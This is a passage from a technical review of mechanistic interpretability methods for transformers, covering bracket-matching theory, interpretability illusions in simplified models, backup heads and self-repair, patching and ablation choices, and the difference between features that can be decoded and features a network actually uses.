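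$$u(q,x)=e^{q^\top Mx}\,W_Vx$$

to the head's output before scaling. (The network also subtracts the average entry from the result.) A complete pair has no effect on which bracket may come next, so the theorem requires its two contributions to cancel:

$$u(q,o)+u(q,c)=0$$

The proof inserts more and more complete bracket pairs into a string. The correct prediction stays the same, but if each pair leaves a remainder, the remainders add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the unmatched bracket contributes a vector of length 1 and every pair leaves a remainder of 0.1 at right angles to it, always in the same direction. After the sum is scaled to length 1, the unmatched bracket's component is 0.61 with 13 pairs but only 0.05 with 200. In the limit, the scaled vector depends only on the inserted pairs, and the type of the unmatched bracket is lost.

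For the contributions to cancel, the two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the attention weights must compensate for any difference in length:

$$e^{q^\top M(o-c)}=\frac{\lVert W_Vc\rVert}{\lVert W_Vo\rVert}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $q$, so the left-hand side must be the same for any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that leave other brackets open:

$$(q-q')^\top M(o-c)=0$$

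Under this balance condition, a head may score an opening bracket higher than its partner, but the difference must not depend on where the network makes its prediction. The condition is necessary as long as the value vectors are not zero after the subtraction. It is also sufficient in the sense that, if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, suitable value vectors and a six-layer MLP can produce a perfect solution. Uniform attention satisfies the condition trivially because $M=0$, and many other patterns also satisfy it.

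Real networks train on short strings and make some errors. A second theorem therefore allows a remainder, as long as the ratio of its size to that of the head's other input is at most a constant divided by the string length $N$. The theorem still requires an extremely small loss. For two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, as in the experiments below, the shortest length it covers is 33, and the loss would have to be below about $10^{-40}$. The loss must be this small to guarantee good predictions even on the rarest string.

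The order of operations also matters. Standard GPT models add the residual stream before scaling, whereas the theorem's network adds it afterwards. Wen and colleagues note that similar conditions are still necessary in standard models but no longer sufficient for strings of every length. As the head averages over more tokens, its output shrinks towards zero, while the residual stream does not.

### One weight matrix in two different networks

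Wen and colleagues make a related argument about weights. They prove that, with high probability, a large transformer with random weights can approximate a smaller target network after pruning alone, which here means setting selected individual weights to zero. The large transformer has four times as many layers as the target, and its layers are wider. After pruning, some of its layers imitate the target, and the others pass their input on almost unchanged.

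The pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network, so for any single weight matrix, one can construct two pruned networks that contain exactly the same version of that matrix but approximate different targets. For example, one could match brackets while the other sorts numbers, and inspecting that matrix alone would not distinguish the two networks.

This result shows that such networks exist, but it does not show that training is likely to find them. It also applies only to methods that inspect one matrix at a time. Elhage and colleagues' composition scores combine matrices from two layers, so the proof does not directly apply to them. Each score still covers only part of a network.

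### What training finds

The theorems leave open whether training tends to produce stack-like solutions. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. Every network predicted at least 97% of the tested closing brackets correctly. Most of the second-layer attention maps were not stack-like, and they differed between random seeds.

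To measure the difference between two attention maps $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the same string, they used

$$\lVert A_1-A_2\rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding attention weights. The main comparison used 40 seeds per architecture and the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`. A further comparison used networks trained on incomplete strings, with 30 seeds for the minimal first layer:

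| First layer | Complete strings | Incomplete strings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with position encodings | 2.20 | 11.92 |
| Trained, without position encodings | 2.27 | 14.51 |
| Minimal | 0.24 | 0.34 |

For complete strings, randomly generated attention maps differed by 2.85 on average, so Wen and colleagues conclude that different seeds lead to very different patterns. However, attention maps can differ by more than this random baseline. Two heads that each put all their attention on a different token differ by 2 at that position, while random patterns over 16 tokens differ by about 0.1. Values above the baseline therefore indicate concentrated patterns with different targets. In the networks trained on incomplete strings, for example, some heads attended mostly to the current position and others to the beginning of the string.

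Fixing the first layer made the patterns much more consistent across seeds. But the shared pattern changed with the form of the first layer's vectors and with the learning rate, and most of these patterns were still not stack-like. Consistency across seeds is therefore not evidence that a network uses the algorithm a researcher expects.

It is also possible to make the reverse mistake and treat a neat attention pattern as an explanation of what a network does. Wen and colleagues trained other transformers to copy bracket strings, and a one-layer network with over 90% accuracy appeared to attend only to closing brackets. That pattern doesn't explain the copying, because a network can copy through the residual stream without using attention.

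Balance predicted how well networks processed longer strings better than the appearance of their attention maps did. Wen and colleagues tested networks with a minimal first layer on strings of 400 to 500 brackets and compared their accuracy with the average size of the remainder left by matched pairs. Networks with larger remainders tended to be less accurate. The correlation disappeared in networks trained on incomplete strings, so it depends on the training data.

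They also added a penalty during training whenever placing a complete group of nested brackets in front of a string changed the network's predictions for that string. This reduced the remainders and improved accuracy on long strings, with both kinds of training data. The improvement supports the theory, but the penalty also directly trains the network to ignore completed brackets, which would probably help on long strings even if the theory were wrong about how the network ignores them.

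### Simplified models that fail on new strings

A summary of a network's internal vectors can be misleading even when the network shows the expected pattern. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) turned such summaries into working models and compared them with the original networks.

They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and 32-dimensional vectors on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of ten. The task was to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Each test set had 20,000 strings:

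| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original models |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the types of the brackets | Perfect |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 tokens | The order of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen structures, over 32 tokens | The order of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen depth | Nesting beyond the training limit | About 75% |

For instance, `[]()` has the same structure as `(){}`, while `[()]` has a different one.

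These networks resembled the construction of Yao and colleagues. The first head attended broadly, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets lay on opposite sides. The second head attended mostly to the last unmatched opening bracket. When Friedman and colleagues plotted the second head's keys and queries along their leading directions, the vectors were arranged by nesting depth. A researcher might reasonably conclude that this head finds that bracket by comparing depths.

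To test how much such a picture captures, they simplified the second head in three ways. In the first, they ran a singular value decomposition (a close relative of PCA) on the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the components along the first few directions. In the second, they grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. The third used no data and gave all the attention to the key with the highest score. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

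The simplified model kept only four of the 32 dimensions and matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures it deviated considerably, although the original was still almost perfect. Simplifying by clustering produced the same kind of gap. Someone who had tested these simplified models only on seen structures would have judged them faithful and then underestimated how well the original generalises.

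The simplified models often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by two, which suggests they had lost some of the information that separates depths such as 3 and 5. Those distinctions were weaker in the leading directions than whether a depth was odd or even, which is a useful clue because a bracket and its partner always have an even number of tokens between them. That clue is often enough in short strings, which rarely contain many candidates two levels apart. An eight-dimensional version also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original network succeeded.

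Restricting attention to the token with the most weight had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original on every test set except the one with greater depths, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original sometimes attended most to the correct bracket but gave other tokens enough attention to make the answer wrong. The simplification removed that error, so it made the network look more accurate than it was.

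Friedman and colleagues describe the results as failures outside the training distribution, but a test in their appendix complicates this. They drew fresh strings from the same distribution as the training data. Almost all of these had unseen structures, because even ten pairs of brackets can form 16,796 different structures, and the results were nearly the same as for long unseen structures. The seen structures were all short, with no more than 30 tokens. The test set of seen structures was therefore unusually easy for dimension reduction and clustering, and an ordinary random sample would have exposed the problem. The third simplification's weakness appeared only on strings of a truly new kind.

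The gap also appeared in larger models, but not in every test. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with four heads per layer on Java functions. Simplified heads matched the original models better on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go. Simplifying a head that resembled an induction head had the largest effect. When that head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model agreed with the original on 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. There was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java functions, or in a test where transformers had to use a familiar verb in new commands.

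### Two different mistakes

The two studies expose different errors. The networks of Wen and colleagues solve the task, but a researcher who looks only for a stack-like attention map could conclude that they have learned no structure. Better plots of the attention weights would not correct this error, because the relevant structure can lie in the value vectors. In the study by Friedman and colleagues, the expected pattern was present, and the error was to assume that a few leading directions contained everything the head used. Examining the whole network would not correct this error if the researcher summarised every layer in the same way and tested the result only on easy strings.

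Vector size may explain why one group found mostly unfamiliar patterns and the other a stack-like one, though neither study tested this. The cancellation solution that Wen and colleagues construct uses a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. Their trained networks needed only 2 × 4 = 8 directions and had 50 dimensions. The language in the other study has 20 × 10 = 200 combinations, and that study's networks had 32 dimensions. Those networks could have used overlapping directions to fit more of them, but looking up one bracket may have been easier to learn. Training networks on both kinds of language at several widths would test this explanation.

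### Describing the whole network

Wen and colleagues write that circuit-level accounts of a particular model remain possible. Their own uniform-attention solution is easy to explain once the value vectors and the MLP are included.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, a 2026 study, extends this approach by translating trained transformers into programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. For strings with one bracket type and a maximum depth of two, the resulting program gave opening and closing brackets different weights instead of simply comparing their numbers. The study connects this to the work of Wen and colleagues, because such an imbalance can be harmless at bounded depth but still cause errors on very long strings. The translation thus exposed an imperfection that accuracy on short strings would hide.

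An account of a whole network also needs a good test, such as the axioms that Palumbo and colleagues proposed for their 2-SAT program. Many studies instead test whether a circuit (a subset of the network's connections) is sufficient. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that such a test can give a higher score to the circuit that reproduces the intact model less well on held-out inputs. Ablating the other connections gives the remaining components unusual inputs, so a circuit can score well because it works well on those inputs. The problem occurred with three ways of scoring the output.

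*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that most of the circuits it tested preserved a model's correct answers but did not adequately account for its errors. The simplified bracket models had a similar weakness. The eight-dimensional version reproduced the original's mistakes at shallow depths but not at greater ones. The version with a single attention target corrected some of the original's mistakes, which improves its bracket matching but makes it a less accurate description of the network.

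### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Researchers can also test an interpretation by its predictions for inputs they did not use to find it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, recommends changing the inputs so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. For brackets, they could vary length and depth separately. A network that cancels pairs imperfectly should get worse as the number of completed pairs grows, even if the nesting is shallow, whereas one that confuses neighbouring depth codes should fail on deep nesting even when the string is short.

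Attention maps can help predict how a model will behave on new inputs even when they don't explain that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks in which several rules fit the training data perfectly. They successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on new inputs from its attention patterns on familiar ones. But when they ablated the pattern, they found that it could suppress the rule it predicted. A correct prediction therefore does not by itself confirm that the pattern causes the behaviour.

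Features shown to have a causal role may still predict a model's behavior more reliably. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compared methods for predicting whether a language model's answer would be correct. Across five tasks, internal features that contributed causally to the answer were more reliable predictors than features that did not, especially on inputs that differed from those used to find the features.

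### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers can also restrict what a network may learn. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose weights are mostly zero, so each part has few connections to trace. One of these models, trained on Python code, has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, a task similar to bracket matching but simpler. A circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections does this almost perfectly, and the published diagram shows all of them.

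Such a circuit is small enough to check completely, so researchers are much less tempted to judge a network by one attention map. But sparse training is inefficient, and it produces a new network instead of explaining an existing one. Restricting a network also helps only if the restriction is the right kind. Wen and colleagues' minimal first layer reduced the variation between seeds by about 90%, but most of the attention maps still looked nothing like a stack.

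## Backup components and what ablation can miss

Removing one component at a time can mislead in much the same way as inspecting one at a time. In the function task, several heads carried information to the answer, yet no single head was necessary for it. An invented network shows how this can happen. Heads A and B can each produce the right answer, and head C plays no part in the task. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus that of the main wrong one:

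| Heads removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 4 |

Write $m(R)$ for the margin after removing the heads in $R$. The effects are then:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{B alone:}\quad & m(\emptyset)-m(B)=4-4=0\\ \text{A and B jointly:}\quad & m(\emptyset)-m(A,B)=4-0=4\\ \text{B, given that A is gone:}\quad & m(A)-m(A,B)=4-0=4\\ \text{C, given that A is gone:}\quad & m(A)-m(A,C)=4-4=0\end{aligned}$$

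B looks as irrelevant as C when each is ablated alone, and only their conditional effects differ. Ablating A and B together has an effect 4 larger than the sum of their single effects. This difference is the interaction between A and B, and B's effect grows by the same amount when A is removed. Testing every combination of components to find such interactions takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

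The table doesn't show whether B supplies the answer all the time or starts to do so only when A's output is missing. Researchers call the second case self-repair. Heads in the same layer cannot react to each other's removal, so when an experimenter removes a first-layer head from a two-layer transformer, only the first MLP and the second layer can react.

### Conditional co-ablation

Most evidence for self-repair comes from pretrained language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early account, reported that later layers of a large model partly compensate for an ablated attention layer. The best-known case comes from the name task that Sun and Toneva also used, in which a model must complete "John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-2 small uses three "name-mover" heads to copy the right name to the output, and that eight "backup name movers" matter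 once those three are ablated.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a preprint, report that removing the three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Their method searches for such backups without knowing them in advance. The experimenter supplies the primary set $S$, here the three name movers, and ablates every other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ removed. The score is

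$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ alone, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ the change when $S$ is already gone. The size of a change $v$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(v)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k\,(v_k-\bar v)^2\Big],\qquad \bar v=\sum_k p_k v_k$$

with $p_k$ the intact model's probability for token $k$. This is a variance, so a change that raises all logits equally counts as zero, and changes to likely tokens count most.

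Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on single components of the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. In a simple case, a network outputs the larger of two signals, 2 from head A and 1 from head B, and ignores a signal of 1 from head C. In the intact model, B and C have the same activation and zero gradient, and ablating either one leaves the output unchanged. Once A is removed, the output is 1 and depends entirely on B, the backup. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

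The change in a head's effect, $\delta z_{u|S}-\delta z_u$, equals the sum of all interactions between $u$ and the removed heads. With three name movers, there are seven interactions: one with each head, one with each pair and one with all three. Instead of measuring every combination, the method obtains the sum from two shared runs and two more for each of the 141 candidates. However, interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

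In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by the effect after removal minus the intact effect placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The figure was 75.8% without the subtraction and 60.3% when ranking by single ablation. But only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups, so even a good ranking can place many other heads near the top. Average precision, which is more sensitive to this, was 0.557 for the first ranking.

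As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing these sets identified the backup heads no better than chance, so the method's results depend on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model.

If the selected heads maintain the answer after the name movers are removed, freezing them at their intact outputs should lower the margin further. Freezing the eight top-scoring heads lowered it by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely. Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests on other sets of heads and prompts, the score's rank correlation with repair measured by freezing averaged only 0.12. In eight other language models, the selected heads completed a circuit better than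 random heads did, but they outperformed a simpler choice, each model's next-strongest induction heads, in only five.

### Ablation as a dose

In another preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether such responses are repair. Suppose a component lowers the right answer's score in proportion to some earlier signal. If an experimenter removes that signal, the component lowers the score less. This looks like compensation, but the component is following the same rule as before.

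They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the difference between right and wrong verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues paired every statement $x$ with a version $x'$ that has the opposite truth value, and varied the core neuron's activation along the line between its two normal values:

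$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a(x)-a(x')\big)$$

A dose of $\lambda=1$ leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict approximately followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

They call a unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ a counterweight, and one with a positive slope a relay. For example, a counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-3$ contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 4 after a full swap. An ablation that lands at the midpoint would show an apparent repair of 3, although no backup component has activated.

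Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. Lines fitted to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

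This is evidence against a sudden switch at one common dose. But the points are averages over many prompts, and a unit that switches suddenly at a different dose on each prompt could also produce a gradual average. Checking the responses prompt by prompt would help distinguish this from a unit that responds gradually on each prompt.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, each with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling that was already active.

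### Recruitment or release?

Under both accounts, some heads contribute more after an ablation. Freezing a head at its intact output prevents that increase whether it comes from a dormant backup switching on or a counterweight pushing less against the answer, so the freezing experiment can't distinguish the two accounts. They differ on what the head does before the ablation, when a dormant backup contributes almost nothing and a counterweight in the everyday sense pushes against the answer.

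The formal definition of a counterweight is looser, because it allows a unit with a negative slope to make a positive contribution in the intact model if $\mathrm{own}_r$ is large enough. Before any ablation, the eight backups together contributed 0.57 towards the right name, so as a group they were neither dormant nor opposed to the answer. The co-ablation score measures growth in the size of an effect, so a head whose effect only shrinks from −2 to 0 gets a negative score. This kind of shrinkage therefore cannot explain the highest scores.

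Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured several of the backups separately. They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt that names three different people, with and without the name movers in place. (L10H2 is head 2 in layer 10.)

| Backup head | Effect with name movers | Effect without name movers |
|---|---|---|
| L10H10, L10H1, L9H0 | Already present | About the same |
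| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

The label "backup" therefore covers different behaviours. The three heads in the first row already contributed in the intact model. L10H2 was nearly inactive, while L11H2 worked against the right answer before the ablation and supported it afterwards. L9H0 could not have been affected by the removal of L9H9, one of the name movers, because both heads are in the same layer.

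Recruitment and release may also occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one from the language model Pythia-410M. The net response of the backup heads grew, while other heads stopped suppressing the token the model was about to predict. The researchers then restored the retrieval heads but hid their direct output from selected later heads. This also stopped the suppression, but it did not reproduce the backup heads' response. A single explanation therefore does not fit both kinds of head, at least in this model.

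### The direction of patching

Redundancy also makes patching results depend on where the experimenter starts. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and inserts one component's activation from a corrupted prompt. Denoising does the reverse and restores one original activation in the corrupted run. Suppose that corrupting the prompt disables heads A and B from the opening example. Noising A has no effect because B still supplies the answer, but denoising A raises the margin from 0 to 4. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the general relation as

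$$\text{noising effect}=\text{denoising effect}+\mathrm{INT}$$

where INT, the interaction, measures how far the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. For head A, the equation is $0=4+(-4)$.

A similar case occurs in GPT-2 small. Restoring the name mover L9H9 raised the margin by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did, but corrupting it lowered the margin by only 0.29. By contrast, nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked among the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. The corrupted prompt contained no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone had little effect. Neither noising nor denoising finds every kind of component, and the same is true of keeping or removing one head in the function task.

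The interaction can be large only if the corruption changes both the component and the rest of the model, and if later layers combine the two non-linearly. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings from noising and denoising were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996). On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the experimenters swapped the two names and 0.509 when they used three different names.

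Interactions between groups of heads can make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Removing the 26 heads of the known name circuit lowered the margin by about 4.8, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Without the circuit, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so removing them as well restored some of the margin.

### Patching and ablation in small transformers

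In these experiments, the components affect one another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching and ablation can disagree even when components don't affect one another. The theory assumes that components add separate contributions to the residual stream, that removing one leaves the others unchanged, and that the decision depends on a weighted sum of the stream's entries.

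Suppose the sign of a decision score determines the answer, and two components each contribute −0.5 to the score on one input and +1 on another. The total is then −1 on the first input and +2 on the second. Patching one component from the second input into the first changes the score from −1 to +0.5, so the answer flips. Ablating that component instead changes the score to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's two contributions, while ablation removes only its contribution on the current input. Neither result therefore predicts the other, even when there is no self-repair.

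To look for this disagreement in trained networks, Khemais used a multi-level lookup task. Each prompt lists three key-value pairs and ends with a marker and a key. One marker means that the network should look up this key's value directly. The other means that a fixed rule has replaced the true key with this one, so the network must undo the replacement first. The main experiments used five four-layer transformers with four heads per layer.

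In a further model trained on the same task, the patching search found one sufficient site, the output of the first MLP. Patching it between the two formats flipped the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs. Khemais then removed from the MLP's output weights the few directions that best distinguished the formats. The model still answered 57% of the prompts with replaced keys correctly. On almost all the others it gave the value of the displayed key, so it could still look up values but no longer undid the replacement. Khemais analysed only models with at least 95% accuracy, so the drop to 57% shows that the site mattered, although it was not necessary on most inputs.

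In one of the five models, ablating a first-layer head made the model treat 93% of the ordinary keys as if they had been replaced. When Khemais also ablated the same layer's MLP, accuracy on ordinary keys was 99.7%, and the model treated 97.7% of the replaced keys as ordinary. The model can therefore handle ordinary keys without the head, although ablating the head alone suggests that it can't. Perhaps the MLP undoes the replacement by default, and the head prevents this when the key is ordinary. Kruthoff's addition networks behaved similarly. Without the decision head they added unwanted carries, and without the final MLP they left out most carries.

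The larger the interaction from ablating several components together, the worse the additive theory predicted the answers (a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 combinations). A threshold on the interaction seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations, but it failed on the other 25, and Khemais withdrew it. The correlation also appeared in a smaller, three-layer model with a different lookup task, but that was a single training run.

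In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais tested the theory on the name task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model. Patching and ablation disagreed in most of the five test cases, but the pattern was weak or absent in at least one. Both papers are single-author preprints.

### What to put in a component's place

The dose scale also shows how much the replacement value matters. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Different ablations then give these doses:

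| Value inserted | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | 4 |
| A dataset mean of 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3, from another prompt | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation here quadruples the strength of the neuron's signal for both the true and the false statement, and reverses the signal for the true one, although it is supposed to remove the signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, so it repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

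*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing activations with means or resampled values removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt requires a person's name, a mean activation can still convey that a name comes next. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next. A poorly chosen mean can also preserve too much information. Li and Janson point out that if only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation.

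Mean ablation can show an effect where resample ablation shows none. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and a later part uses only its square. The mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the square from 1 to 0. Resampling always inserts +1 or −1, so the square stays 1. The appendix of *The Hydra Effect* explains that mean ablation tests the effect of the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of different activations. It describes resampling as probably the most principled choice, but even a natural activation can be unnatural when combined with the rest of another prompt.

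### Tests on models with known mechanisms

Researchers can check circuit-finding methods on models whose mechanism they already know, such as those Tracr produces by compiling a program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 such programs and found essentially none in 99 of them. Tracr stores each program variable in its own subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects are mostly additive. A method can therefore do well on compiled models without being tested on the redundancy found in GPT-2 small.

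*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* used a different benchmark, InterpBench, whose partly synthetic models come with specified mechanisms. The study compared these with four tasks in pretrained language models. For each task, four automated methods proposed circuits of equal size. The usual sufficiency score can prefer the circuit that reproduces the intact model less well, and the table shows how often it did:

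| Replacement outside the circuit | Pretrained language models | Models with known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The comparison favours resampling somewhat, because the researchers also used it to decide which circuit was better. Even so, the difference was large in one InterpBench task, where they compared the known mechanism with altered circuits of the same size. With zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of these comparisons, and it matched the intact model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in 1.1% of comparisons.

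To test whether the replaced signals were responsible, the researchers took 100 wrong preferences and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the preferences, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred with resampling. The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per case and checked the successful sets on new prompts. The surrounding signals can therefore change which circuit is preferred, but the result doesn't show that every restored signal belongs to the mechanism.

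A circuit can also reproduce the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. In another InterpBench task, the circuits from one automated method matched all of the intact model's answers, while the known mechanism matched 97.8% of them.

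## When a feature can be decoded and when it is used

A single head or MLP can carry several features at once, so an ablation showing that the component matters doesn't show which of its features the network uses. PCA, similarity matrices and probes can find features in the component's output, but they don't show whether the network uses them. To study the difference between decoding and use, researchers have chosen features and trained networks to compute them.

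### Features learned equally well but represented unequally

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained four-layer MLPs to report two features of the same input through separate outputs. Each input was 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd, so changing any one of the four reversed the answer. The remaining digits were noise. The networks learned both features perfectly and reported them correctly for new inputs.

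The researchers then examined the layer just before the output, where both features have the same role because the network only has to read each one out with a weighted sum. They measured how much of the variance in the layer's vectors each feature explained, much as Tang and colleagues did for positions. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that discusses these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

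Part of the difference arises because networks learn the easy feature first. Its share of the variance kept growing long after they had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The hard feature can also be represented in more ways. For example, a network can compute XOR, the two-digit version of this feature, from different intermediate results, so the variance due to the computation can be spread over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance from all 16 combinations of the four digits, the gap disappeared. Researchers can do this analysis only if they already know which inputs matter.

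Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers that classified letter sequences, features earlier in the output generally explained more variance than later ones.

The bias can differ within one network. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about nested brackets. The maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, but the type of the first bracket, a simpler feature, explained the most just before the output. The bias can also reverse, as in some image networks that represented shape more strongly than colour although they learned colour faster. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias simply by giving complex features more weight.

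### How a plot can omit a feature the network needs

As an invented example, suppose a network has to report two features, $a$ and $b$, each of which is +1 or −1. Its last vector is

$$(5a,\ 2c,\ b)$$

where $c$ is a third value, also +1 or −1, that has nothing to do with the task. All three vary independently. The output layer reads the signs of the first and third entries and ignores the second.

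| Feature | Share of variance | Cosine similarity of two vectors that differ only in this feature | Accuracy of a linear probe | Effect of reversing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 83% | −0.67 | 100% | First answer changes |
| $c$ | 13% | 0.73 | 100% | None |
| $b$ | 3% | 0.93 | 100% | Second answer changes |

A PCA plot of the two leading directions shows $a$ and $c$ but not $b$. A network that kept only those directions would always output $a$ correctly but would do no better than chance on $b$. A difference in $b$ barely changes the entries of a similarity matrix. A probe can decode $b$, but it decodes $c$ just as easily, so it can't show that the network uses $b$ and doesn't use $c$.

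The trained MLPs behaved similarly. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two principal components, one MLP still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When a network had more easy features to learn, the hard feature moved to later components. Li and McClelland's PCA of sorted objects could likewise have missed a feature that their model needed.

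Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the output of the two-feature network can depend on only two directions in its last layer. Most directions would then have no effect on the answers but would count as much as the two that do.

Comparisons between networks can also mislead. The researchers found that two networks that both computed hard features could appear less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones, with both Euclidean and cosine distances. Sun and Toneva's comparison of interpretations depends on how well a linear map converts one network's vectors into another's, so it could share this weakness.

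Conversely, a unit can be strongly active without the network relying on it much. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a small feed-forward network that predicts the properties of animals. They set many combinations of its task units to zero and gave more weight to combinations that left performance high. Those combinations zero an irrelevant unit about half the time and a necessary unit almost never. Importance tended to rise with activation (a correlation of 0.66), but many strongly active units had low importance.

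A network could in principle also use a feature that no linear probe can find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. In a much simplified version, someone who wants to compute 3 + 4 could first add the secret numbers 58 and 21, which gives 61 and 25. Anyone can add these to get 86, but only someone who knows the secret numbers can subtract them to recover 7. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and nothing suggests that trained networks use it.

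### Editing one feature at a time

To test whether a network uses a feature, an experimenter can change the feature within a vector and observe the output. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical vectors for "feature present" and "feature absent" and added a multiple of it to the vector for each test input:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(\bar x_{\text{present}}-\bar x_{\text{absent}})$$

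A large enough positive or negative $\lambda$ could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. The same was true for the hard feature, unless the edit was extremely large.

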